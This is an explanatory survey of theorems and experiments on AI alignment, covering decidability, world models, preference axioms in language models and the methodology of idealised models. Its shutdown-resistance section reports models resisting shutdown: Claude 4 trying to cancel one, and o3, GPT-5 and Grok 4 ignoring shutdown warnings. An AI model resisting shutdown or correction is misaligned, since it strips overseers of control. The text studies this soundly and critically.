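In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems. They argue that developers can instead start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input is *L* bits long, its safety is decidable because someone could in principle test all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. Doing so isn't practical, since even a 300-bit input, which is less than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values.

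A filter takes less work. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default it accepts. As long as both programs halt, this guarantees that the judge accepts every final output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. If the judge can't recognise a harmful plan, the guarantee still holds but doesn't protect anyone from that plan.

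Agents that call a language model repeatedly raise another problem, because the loop might never end even if each call does. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, or a penalty that accumulates until it exceeds any possible reward. A counter that the agent can't alter is more secure, because it stops the loop regardless of the agent's goals, whereas the penalty works only if the agent really does maximise the utility function that includes it.

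Halting alone doesn't make safety decidable, despite the paper's title. For any program T, we can write another that takes a number *n*, runs T for *n* steps, and prints "harm" if T has halted by then and "fine" if not. This program halts on every input, but it prints "harm" for some *n* if and only if T halts, so no general method can determine which programs of this kind are safe. The neural network avoids the problem because its inputs also have a fixed length, so there are only finitely many to check. Designers who want safety to be decidable must therefore limit both the running time and the inputs.

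In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that Melo and colleagues have shown only that one fixed, finite system is decidable. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. A guarantee for one piece of hardware therefore doesn't automatically extend to every other. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself.

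This is a good objection to certifying a system once and then letting it rewrite itself freely. But designers could build a system that installs a change only after a checker has verified a proof that the change preserves safety. If the first version is safe and every installed change keeps it safe, all later versions are safe too. The system would reject some harmless improvements because nobody could prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such methods but regards them as sacrifices, partly because the paper's definition of a general AI includes open-ended self-modification. Under that definition, a system that installs only verified changes might not count as general, however capable it was.

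Gumbau Mezquita adds that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor. If the AI has to supply a proof, proof checkers such as Isabelle and Lean are a counterexample, because they can check proofs by authors far more capable than they are. As with Nash's theorem, somebody still has to state correctly what the proof should establish.

Arguments from undecidability are still in use. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But Turing's theorem also applies to every general-purpose programming language, and people routinely write predictable programs in those languages.

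### Titles and what engineers can use

| Work | Claim in the title or announcement | What an engineer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley | Shutdown is an engineering puzzle | A list of conditions, at least one of which a reliably shutdownable agent must violate |
| Ismail | A no-go theorem constrains artificial general intelligence | A reason not to let opponents learn a machine's exact plan |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Superintelligence cannot be contained | A reason to choose in advance which errors a safety checker may make |
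| Melo and colleagues | Machines that halt resolve undecidability | Limits on running time, and a filter that is as good as its judge |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Alignment is unverifiable | A reason to verify again after every modification |

Some of these claims became more careful over time. The preprint abstract of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) called "such containment" impossible in principle. By 2021 the wording was "total containment", which is closer to what the proof supports, but the title hadn't changed. The journal version of the game-theoretic paper, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024), replaced "No-Go Theorem" in its subtitle with "model of human vs machine interaction".

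King's College London's announcement, *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), listed the three conditions and reported that if the human player meets them, "an AGI cannot exist". But most people take "AGI" to mean a machine that can do roughly what people can do, and such a machine could exist even if it sometimes lost the centipede game.

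## How can we check whether a real system meets a theorem's assumptions?

So far we have mostly judged bridge premises by argument, but researchers can also test them. Some break one of a theorem's assumptions on purpose and measure how much of its conclusion still holds. Others test an assumption directly, or look for the behaviour that the theorem predicts. Looking for predicted behaviour gives the most striking results but the weakest evidence that a theorem applies.

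### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

A theorem in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer than the good regulator theorem to showing that a capable agent contains something it could use to make predictions. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent always knows which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. Its goal is a series of steps to complete in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. The goal's depth is the number of steps in the longest series. A "world model" here is a list of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

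The main assumption limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The assumption is only about competence, so the agent doesn't have to obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

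To see how the proof works, suppose a sticky door opens on 20% of pushes, and we want to learn this figure from a robot's choices. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It presses either a green or a red button, then pushes the door 20 times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot can't influence the door, so its only decision is which button to press. When *k* is 3, red has a 59% chance of success and green has 41%. When *k* is 4, red has 37% and green has 63%. A competent robot therefore switches from red to green when *k* reaches 4, and dividing 4 by the 20 pushes gives the 20% we wanted to learn.

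A less competent robot gives a rougher answer. With δ at 0.2, the robot must still switch at 4, because choosing the worse button at 3 or 4 would cost it more than a fifth of its chance of success. With δ at 0.5, it could switch at 3, 4 or 5. The general theorem is that if *p* is the true probability, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The goal with 20 pushes has a depth of 41, because the button counts as one step and each push as two, the push and its result. With *p* and δ both at 0.2, the largest possible error is √(0.32/32) = 0.1. If the robot is equally competent at goals with 80 pushes, which have a depth of 161, the largest error falls to √(0.32/128) = 0.05. The error can also be small for a poor agent if it can handle long goals. An agent with δ at 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but at a depth of 321 the largest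 error is again 0.1.

The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If all the actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal short-sighted agent's choices put no limits on these probabilities.

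### Breaking the competence assumption

If an agent always fails at some achievable goal, its δ is 1, the formula divides by zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Real agents probably do fail completely at some goals, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that break the assumption in this way. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. However much training the agents had, they failed completely at some goals of every depth. The researchers then used a simplified version of the method in the proof to recover the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors were:

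| Depth setting of the questions | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The theorem's conclusion held fairly well even though its guarantee didn't apply. Better-trained agents could handle longer goals, and the average error shrank as those goals got longer, at about the rate in the theorem.

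The errors in the bottom row probably come from the agents rather than the method. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 20% from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table. So the method seems to have recovered nearly everything these agents had learned.

However, the researchers built these agents to learn a table of probabilities and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can find a world model in an incompetent agent that has one, but not that an agent built without one would develop it. Competence on average also doesn't guarantee that the method can recover every probability. The proof uses only a small set of goals for each probability, so an agent could fail at just those goals, making that probability unrecoverable, while its average over all goals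 hardly changed.

We can also weaken an assumption by proving a better theorem. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, a robot could satisfy the assumption for the door goals by tossing a coin to pick a button, because it would succeed exactly half the time, whatever *k* is, and that is always at least half of the best possible chance. We would learn nothing about the door from its choices. For a robot with δ at 0.2, allowing random choices raises the largest possible error at a depth of 41 from 0.1 to about 0.21. Cifuentes also proves that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement of the theorem required.

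The preprint by Richens and colleagues is now titled *General agents contain world models*, while the version in the conference proceedings still has "need" in place of "contain". They don't give a reason for the change. "Contain" is closer to what they prove, because "need" suggests that the agent uses the model. Suppose an enormous table lists a good action for every goal and situation. We could work out the door's probability from its entries, so the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense, but a robot that looked up its actions there would never make a prediction. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. The slogan on their conference poster, "Agents = World models", omits this distinction.

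### Asking language models what they prefer

The axioms behind expected utility are about preferences, so we can test whether a system satisfies them by asking what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions, asked which event they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a set of utilities, with some random noise, to each model's answers.

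The most capable models largely satisfied transitivity. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of events formed a cycle. If a model answered by tossing a coin, a quarter of the triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This was also true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates.

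Completeness is harder to test with forced choices, because a model must answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues used confidence as a stand-in for completeness and found that larger models answered more decisively and consistently. But a model that splits its answers evenly could be indifferent or have a gap in its preferences. Researchers could distinguish the two by improving one option slightly and asking again, as in Thornley's Fabergé egg example.

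The format of the questions can also distort the results. If a model always answers "A", swapping the options and averaging the results makes it look indifferent between everything, although its answers may not depend on the options at all. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes checking for this directly by using both labels for the same alternative. A model without this bias should give each label half the probability, which researchers can read from the model's output.

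*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility test on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, with questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The researchers fitted a single ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the others. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

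An axiom has to hold for every choice. Suppose a model ranks ten options from 1 to 10 and follows this ranking in every choice except one, where it picks option 10 over option 1. The ranking predicts 44 of its 45 choices, or 98%. Yet options 1 and 10 form a cycle with each of the other eight, so 8 of the 120 possible triples are circular. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore doesn't apply to this model, and we can't use the theorem to work out how nearly its conclusion holds.

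A model's answers to questions may also be poor evidence of what it would do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. The subtitle of the 2026 study includes the phrase "utility-behavior gap".

### One ranking or several?

When a model's answers conflict, researchers usually treat the conflict as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each question covered 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both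 orders and with four wordings of the question.

If a model has a single ranking and the noise is the same for every item, it should choose the first of three ranked items over the third at least as often as it chooses the first over the second or the second over the third. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than chance would allow. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman to save the athlete. The violations were still significant when the researchers tested one wording and one order at a time, so sensitivity to wording can't be the whole explanation.

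The rule is stricter than transitivity, though. Suppose a model always prefers a holiday plus $10 to the same holiday alone, but picks at random between either of these and a new bicycle. Under the rule, the holiday plus $10 should always beat the bicycle, because it always beats a holiday that ties with the bicycle. The model breaks the rule even though it has no circular preferences. It has a gap in its preferences between the bicycle and the two holiday options, so some of the violations may be evidence of incompleteness instead of intransitivity.

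Chawla and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Mazeika and colleagues' method. But that method allows the noise to differ between events, so it could fit the bicycle example by giving the bicycle a highly variable utility. It couldn't fit the example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because the preferences among them really do form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each consistent, and follows one of them when it answers. The combined answers can then be circular, like the votes of the board that Bales describes. This account often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. The researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of about five rankings for the car dilemmas, while Gemma 4 31B used one for the dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The highest estimates are the least certain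 because the method was less accurate in simulations with five rankings.

OLMo 3 7B used nearly five rankings to compare the populations of cities. Because that question has a right answer, the different rankings are more likely to come from gaps in the model's knowledge than from different sets of values. Such gaps might also explain some of the results about jokes and dilemmas.

If Chawla and colleagues are right, a bridge premise about "the model's preferences" isn't specific enough to test. Each of the model's rankings might obey the axioms even though the model as a whole doesn't. The model's behavior in a long task would then depend on whether it kept to one ranking or switched between them, and we can't find that out by asking separate questions about pairs of options.

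### Tests of shutdown resistance

Other researchers test for the predicted behaviour instead of checking the assumptions. The power-seeking theorems are about reward functions that make avoiding shutdown optimal, so tests in which language models resist shutdown can seem to confirm them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews this evidence. In one 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it tried to get the shutdown cancelled. Such a case shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it does.

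Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues measured how often models resist shutdown. As Thorstad reports, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt made clear that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and 2% when it said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

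Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind added information to the strengthened instructions and tested three leading models. Telling the models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. So did telling them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems sometimes resist shutdown, but argues that this is weak evidence that future systems will do so when that would be catastrophic. Thorstad discounts the maths test because it was a single study of one task in which nothing harmful could happen, clearer instructions removed the resistance, and Grok 4 accounted for most of it. The point about Grok 4 is fair only for prompts that told the models to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time, and users won't always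 include it.

### The same behaviour with other causes

Suppose a theorem shows that any system that satisfies assumptions A will avoid shutdown. Seeing a system avoid shutdown doesn't prove that it satisfies A, because systems that don't satisfy A may avoid shutdown too. For example, the program in our hallway that picks its final state at random usually avoids the off switch.

There are several possible explanations for what happened in the maths test:

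| Why the model kept working | If told that shutdown comes first | If told that it will be wiped out and replaced |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to go on existing | Should still resist | Should resist at least as much |
| It wants the problems solved, whatever the user says | Should still resist | Should still resist |
| It thinks the user wants the problems solved first | Should comply | Should comply, since the user plainly means it |
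| It doesn't understand what complying involves | May go on failing until someone explains | Should change little |

The power-seeking theorems fit the second row best, because they don't assume that an agent values its own existence. The results fit the third row better, except for Grok 4, which kept resisting shutdown after two fairly clear instructions. The effect of explaining how to shut down suggests that misunderstanding also played some part.

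These results don't settle whether the model was confused or pursuing a goal, because an instruction can change a system's goal as well as clear up a confusion. A model that pursued only what its latest prompt asked for would also comply when told to, and might resist strongly under a different prompt. Researchers could test this by giving the model a goal that conflicts with shutdown and varying how much it would lose by complying. The model should resist more often as the loss grows if it is weighing outcomes, but about equally often if it is confused.

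We learn more from a test when rival explanations of a model's behavior predict different results. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model weighs outcomes as the theorem assumes, and an 80% chance that it is only following what it takes to be its instructions. If the model has a 90% chance of resisting shutdown under the first explanation and an 80% chance under the second, seeing it resist raises the 20% only to 22%. Now suppose we explain the shutdown to the model and it stops resisting, which has a probability of 10% under the first explanation and 80% under the second. On its own, this result would lower the 20% to 3%.

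Failed predictions are more useful in principle, because if A implies C and a system doesn't do C, then it doesn't satisfy A. We used this reasoning to show that Stockfish doesn't play perfectly. But it doesn't work for the power-seeking theorems, because a model that accepts shutdown might have one of the reward functions that favour shutdown. To test whether training usually produces agents that avoid shutdown, we would have to train many agents separately and count how many avoid it. Schlatter's thirteen models are not such a sample, because a few companies built them with similar methods and chose what to train them for.

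Thorstad also argues that an agent's preferences before a command may not predict its behaviour after one. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things he finds on walks, but he drops them when told to, because his preference changes once he receives the command. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own values had changed, but they add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. To predict how a model will respond to a shutdown request, we need to know what it prefers after receiving one.

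### Assumptions that nobody can test yet

To measure regret, we have to know how well the best possible agent would do. Richens and colleagues could calculate this because they had generated the environment themselves, but nobody knows the best possible chance of success at running a small company for a year. We can compare an AI with the best person or program so far, but if a better strategy exists, the AI's regret is larger than we measured.

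The continuity axiom is about arbitrarily small probabilities, but however many questions we ask a model, we have to stop at some smallest probability. The model might refuse every risk we try and accept the next smaller one. It might also accept a one-in-a-million risk of a terrible outcome and still refuse a smaller risk, because it treats such tiny numbers inconsistently. At best, we can check the range of risks that the system is likely to face.

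The power-seeking models also make assumptions about goals, which we can't observe directly. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks at random among the goals compatible with it is hard to check, because those goals lead to different behaviour only in new situations. Researchers could train hundreds of small agents, put them in the same unfamiliar situation and see whether their choices are spread out as the assumption implies. Repeating this with the largest language models would cost far too much, and small agents may not generalise the way those models do.

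Researchers cannot safely test the situation that Thorstad thinks matters most, in which a system receives a shutdown request while its actions are about to cause a catastrophe. They can simulate it, but a system that detects the simulation may behave differently than it would if the danger were real.

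## Can a theorem with false assumptions still teach us about AI?

Most theorems about AI rest on at least one assumption that everybody knows is false, but they can still be useful. Galileo learned how bodies fall by ignoring friction, and a ball on a smooth ramp does roughly what his laws predict. But an assumption can also be so far from the truth that the theorem no longer describes the systems we want to understand. The AI researchers Alex Turner and Richard Ngo disagreed online about whether assuming optimal behaviour is harmless or has this effect.

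### The spherical cow

Turner had been proving that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, and defended the work by citing the old joke in which a physicist, asked for advice by a dairy farmer, begins by assuming that the cow is a sphere. Ngo thought it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. He asked what the optimal policy for a human would be, meaning the best arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants. Such a person would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what actual people do.

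Turner answered that developers often use training methods that provably reach an optimal policy eventually, so we should know what that policy is like. Anyone who thinks a safety proposal would fail with an optimal agent but work with a trained one should be able to explain why. Optimal behaviour is also easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour. Turner argued that we learn more by starting with a simplified model and adding the differences that matter than by refusing to consider simplified models.

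Turner admitted in a footnote that the proofs are about methods that store a separate entry for every situation, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that hardly any of the theoretical results hold for approximate methods such as neural networks, so we have almost no proofs that agents of practical interest will reach an optimal policy. He also said we don't have to understand perfect agents before imperfect ones. For example, he was sure that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, was not going to take over the world, even though he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the game.

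### A cheat sheet is not a skill

Ngo's deeper objection was that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon from the one we want to understand. For a small problem, an optimal policy can be a table that lists the right action for every situation. Ngo called this a cheat sheet and said it resembles skill only in very simple cases. He compared it to Blockhead, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say, so we would not study it to find out how intelligence works.

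Two chess programs that choose the same moves can perform differently after a rule change. In endings with five pieces, a tablebase and a search engine may agree on every familiar position. If somebody changes one rule of chess, a programmer has to recompute the tablebase from scratch before it is useful again, but the search engine can still find many good moves once she corrects its list of legal ones. We would therefore be wrong to predict how one program performs in a new game from how the other does.

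Ngo also gave a new version of the spherical cow example, in which modeling the cow as a sphere requires making it infinitely heavy. This model actually predicts that the cow will swallow the hill, although it seems to predict that the cow will roll down it.

Turner's best reply compared two arguments. In the first, the laws of physics allow an agent to become a god by carrying out a long, convoluted series of actions. Nearly every optimal agent would do this at once, but a real agent might never discover the series, so we can't conclude anything about real agents from this argument. In the second, shutdown is a single state that an agent can't leave, and most goals are better served by staying on. People can see this without unlimited computing power, so an agent at least as clever as people can too. Similarly, Turner couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move, but could predict that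 Kasparov wouldn't let Turner checkmate him in two moves.

This reply replaces optimality with the much weaker assumption that the agent notices easily noticed advantages. It deals with the objection about the infinitely heavy cow, but not with Ngo's doubts about goals. Developers choose a reward function for training, but a system's later behaviour depends on the goals it learned, and the goals that networks tend to learn may be very unlike a random sample of reward functions. For example, neural networks might find it much easier to learn rules of conduct than to plan for outcomes. Training on almost any reward function could then produce agents that score well and have no particular reason to stay switched on. Turner accepted that this was important, and made only the narrower claim that the theorems help us understand what a superintelligent agent won't do if it has the goal its designers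 specified.

### What Turner still defends

Turner later added a note to the exchange that said Ngo had been very right about optimal policies. Turner called the failure to listen a serious error that had made the research much less useful. But Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting if we apply them to agents that contain a utility function and use it to choose among the plans they can represent.

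This reading fits the can-collecting robot that calculates its actions but excludes the one with the lookup table. It also means that whether the library counts as one state or a hundred, one for each desk, depends on which outcomes the robot distinguishes when it plans, rather than on who describes the building.

But the bridge premise is harder to establish, because somebody has to look inside the system and find a utility function and a planner. We would still need to know which utility functions training tends to produce.

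### Billiards and the height of Oscar winners

Economists have argued about a similar question since 1953, when Milton Friedman published "The Methodology of Positive Economics". Friedman held that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts, not by how realistic its assumptions are. He gave the example of an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he had worked out the angles with the formulas of physics. The formulas predict his shots well even though he doesn't use them. Friedman thought economists may likewise assume that firms calculate their most profitable prices, if the resulting predictions are good.

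Someone might defend the power-seeking theorems in the same way. It wouldn't matter that no AI is optimal, as long as AI systems do what optimal ones would.

Pfleiderer (2014), in *Camaleones*, argues that nobody could follow Friedman's rule literally. If we try a vast number of formulas for predicting next year's US inflation from this year's data, many will fit the past, and some of those will keep predicting well for several years by luck. One might use the average height of the men who won Oscars. We would reject it anyway, because we know that actors' heights don't affect prices. Physicists accept the strange assumptions of quantum mechanics because experiments confirm its predictions to many decimal places, but economists have no record like that.

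Predictive success is a good reason to trust a model in the kind of situation where it has succeeded, but it may not carry over to new ones. In the video game CoinRun, "it wants the coin" and "it wants the end of the level" predicted an agent's behaviour in training equally well, but only the second was right when researchers moved the coin. The situations that worry people most are ones no AI has been in yet, so when we use a theorem to predict what advanced AI will do in them, we have to rely more on whether the theorem's assumptions are realistic.

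### Caricatures and credible worlds

In 1978, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian distinguished two kinds of models with false assumptions. A FutureLearn course quotes their view that an approximation's conclusions may be roughly true because its assumptions are "sufficiently close to the truth". Caricatures exaggerate one feature of an economy, even to the point of distortion, to give an impression of its effect.

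We can check an approximation by measuring how far off its assumptions are, as with Alice's error rate in the off-switch game. We already know that a caricature's assumptions are far off, so we can instead check it by drawing a different caricature of the same feature and seeing whether we reach the same conclusion. The robot in the hallway is a caricature that exaggerates the fact that an agent has fewer options once it is off. It leaves out nearly everything else, including the people who built the robot.

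Sugden (2000) asks in *Credible Worlds* how we can learn about the real world from models like this. One of his examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars. Each owner knows how good her car is, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose the cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no one buys a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

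Akerlof's conclusion that no one sells used cars is literally false. Sugden takes the model to show, in an extreme form, a tendency for bad cars to drive out good ones. He divides the argument into three claims: a pattern occurs in the world, a cause is present, and the cause tends to produce the pattern. Akerlof's mathematics supports only the third. The other two need evidence, and Akerlof gave none that owners of nearly new cars know much more about their cars than buyers do.

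The size of the effect also depends on how much more each car is worth to a buyer than to its owner. If it were worth more than twice as much, all the cars could sell at $2,000.

Sugden's other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a board of 64 squares. If fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, we move it to the nearest empty square where at least a third are. Schelling found that the coins end up in sharply separated clusters, although the rule never requires a coin to be in the majority. He suggested trying different starting positions and rules, and Sugden confirmed the result with a computer program.

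According to Sugden, models with false assumptions describe imaginary worlds rather than simplifying the real one. We reason from these worlds to ours by induction, much as we might reason from several cities we know to one we don't. The inference is stronger if the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could have been real. Sugden's later note *How fictional accounts can explain* (2013) argues that a false account can explain something by being similar to it.

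For the power-seeking theorems, Sugden's three claims would be that AI systems avoid shutdown, that they have goals that extra options would help them achieve, and that having such goals makes systems avoid shutdown. The theorems support at most the last claim.

AI researchers have an advantage over economists like Akerlof, who couldn't build his town of car owners. Anybody can program the hallway and train an agent in it, so researchers don't have to start from an imaginary case. They have already built similar small worlds to test other proposals. They still have to reason from small agents to large ones, and how well that works depends on how similarly the two learn.

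### Removing friction and adding walls

Sugden (2009), in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, considers a rival account, in which models isolate the "capacity" of a cause to produce an effect. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is closely associated with this idea and has used it to criticise economists' faith in rigour. For example, Galileo reduced friction by rolling balls down smooth ramps. What he learned about gravity is still true when friction returns, because gravity still pulls in the same way.

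Cartwright argues that many false assumptions in economics are there to make a proof possible. Economists have few general principles and can't derive much from those alone, so they add details, such as how many periods people live for or who can trade with whom. The conclusion then follows rigorously within the model, but it may depend on these details, so we can't assume that the cause being studied would have the same effect without them.

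We can excuse the assumption that our robot steers perfectly as a simplification, because it only removes a disturbance. But the result depends on the assumption that there is one way to be off and two ways to be on. With a single room behind the door, half of the reward functions would favour the switch. We therefore need evidence that real systems divide up the world in that way.

### Chameleons

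Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions there without enough criticism (*Chameleons*, 2020). *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) reprints his explanation of how this happens. A theorist called Q publishes a model, perhaps just to explore some assumptions, and others start to write that "Q shows that X". This should be short for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions", but some readers take X to be a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, these readers reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X is an empirical matter and we must take it seriously until somebody refutes it.

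Pfleiderer gives as an example a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz. Its title said that high leverage, or heavy borrowing, is optimal for banks. DeAngelo and Stulz explained in the introduction that their model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and other important influences. Their main results are also about banks whose assets carry no risk, which do best to fund themselves entirely with deposits. The following year, The Economist cited the paper in an article warning against making banks hold more capital. In Pfleiderer's parody, the fictitious economists Bacardi and Mondavi prove that people should drink alcohol all their waking hours, using a model without liver disease or drunk driving.

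Pfleiderer thinks a skilled theorist can find assumptions to support almost any conclusion within a wide range. The mere existence of a model in which X is true is therefore very weak evidence for X. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, for example, choosing different weights changes the outcome for people from harm to benefit.

People can turn AI theorems into chameleons in the same way. The claim "Turner and colleagues show that AI will seek power" leaves out the assumptions, and Turner and colleagues warned against that conclusion. Reassuring theorems are just as easy to misuse. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its assistant is safe because a theorem about the off-switch game shows that uncertain machines defer to people. When the regulator asks how often the assistant misreads its users, the company answers that the game is only a simple model. The company can use the theorem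 as a thought experiment, but to use it as evidence of safety, it has to answer the regulator's question.

### An ideal that nobody could run

So far we have treated idealised theories as predictions, but some researchers want to use them as standards. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, try to define exactly what it means to choose the best available action. Nobody could run the resulting procedure on a computer, but practical programs would approximate it. Without such a standard, they argue, we can't justify much confidence in a program that is meant to make good decisions.

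They don't think testing is enough, because a capable system may meet situations that its programmers never imagined. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search process modelled on evolution to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. The result was a makeshift radio that used the circuit board's tracks to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. In a simulation without those computers, the process would have had to evolve an ordinary oscillator.

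Soares and Fallenstein also argue that we can't leave an AI to correct its own method of making decisions. Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. According to causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause the copy's, and it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does, so it defects. The copy reasons the same way, so both get 1.

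Causal decision theory recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate if it can do so before it is copied, because the copy will then cooperate too. If the agent can only rewrite itself after the copying, the theory recommends no change, because the rewrite would not affect the copy.

Their preferred alternative is updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses a whole policy and accounts for identical programs giving identical outputs. One version searches for proofs of what would follow from each policy. Running it would require a machine that solves the halting problem, but they call this forgivable in a definition.

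A definition can be useful even if no computer can carry it out, as with the definition of a perfect game of chess. But Soares and Fallenstein's definition of a good decision could still be wrong, and they describe a case in which it has an uncomfortable result. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human playing against the updateless agent knows that it can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, and its skill at prediction leaves it with less money.

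An ideal can also be a bad guide to practice. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. They suspect, but do not claim to prove, that such designs are poor starting points for building programs that work well with limited time.

### Momentum or fitness?

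In the 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", Ngo questioned whether there is an ideal to find. He suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum has a short, exact definition that applies to every moving body. Fitness is also real and useful, but what makes an animal fit depends on many details of its body and surroundings that no short formula captures. He also suspected that people who look for the one correct decision theory tacitly assume that intelligence is like momentum.

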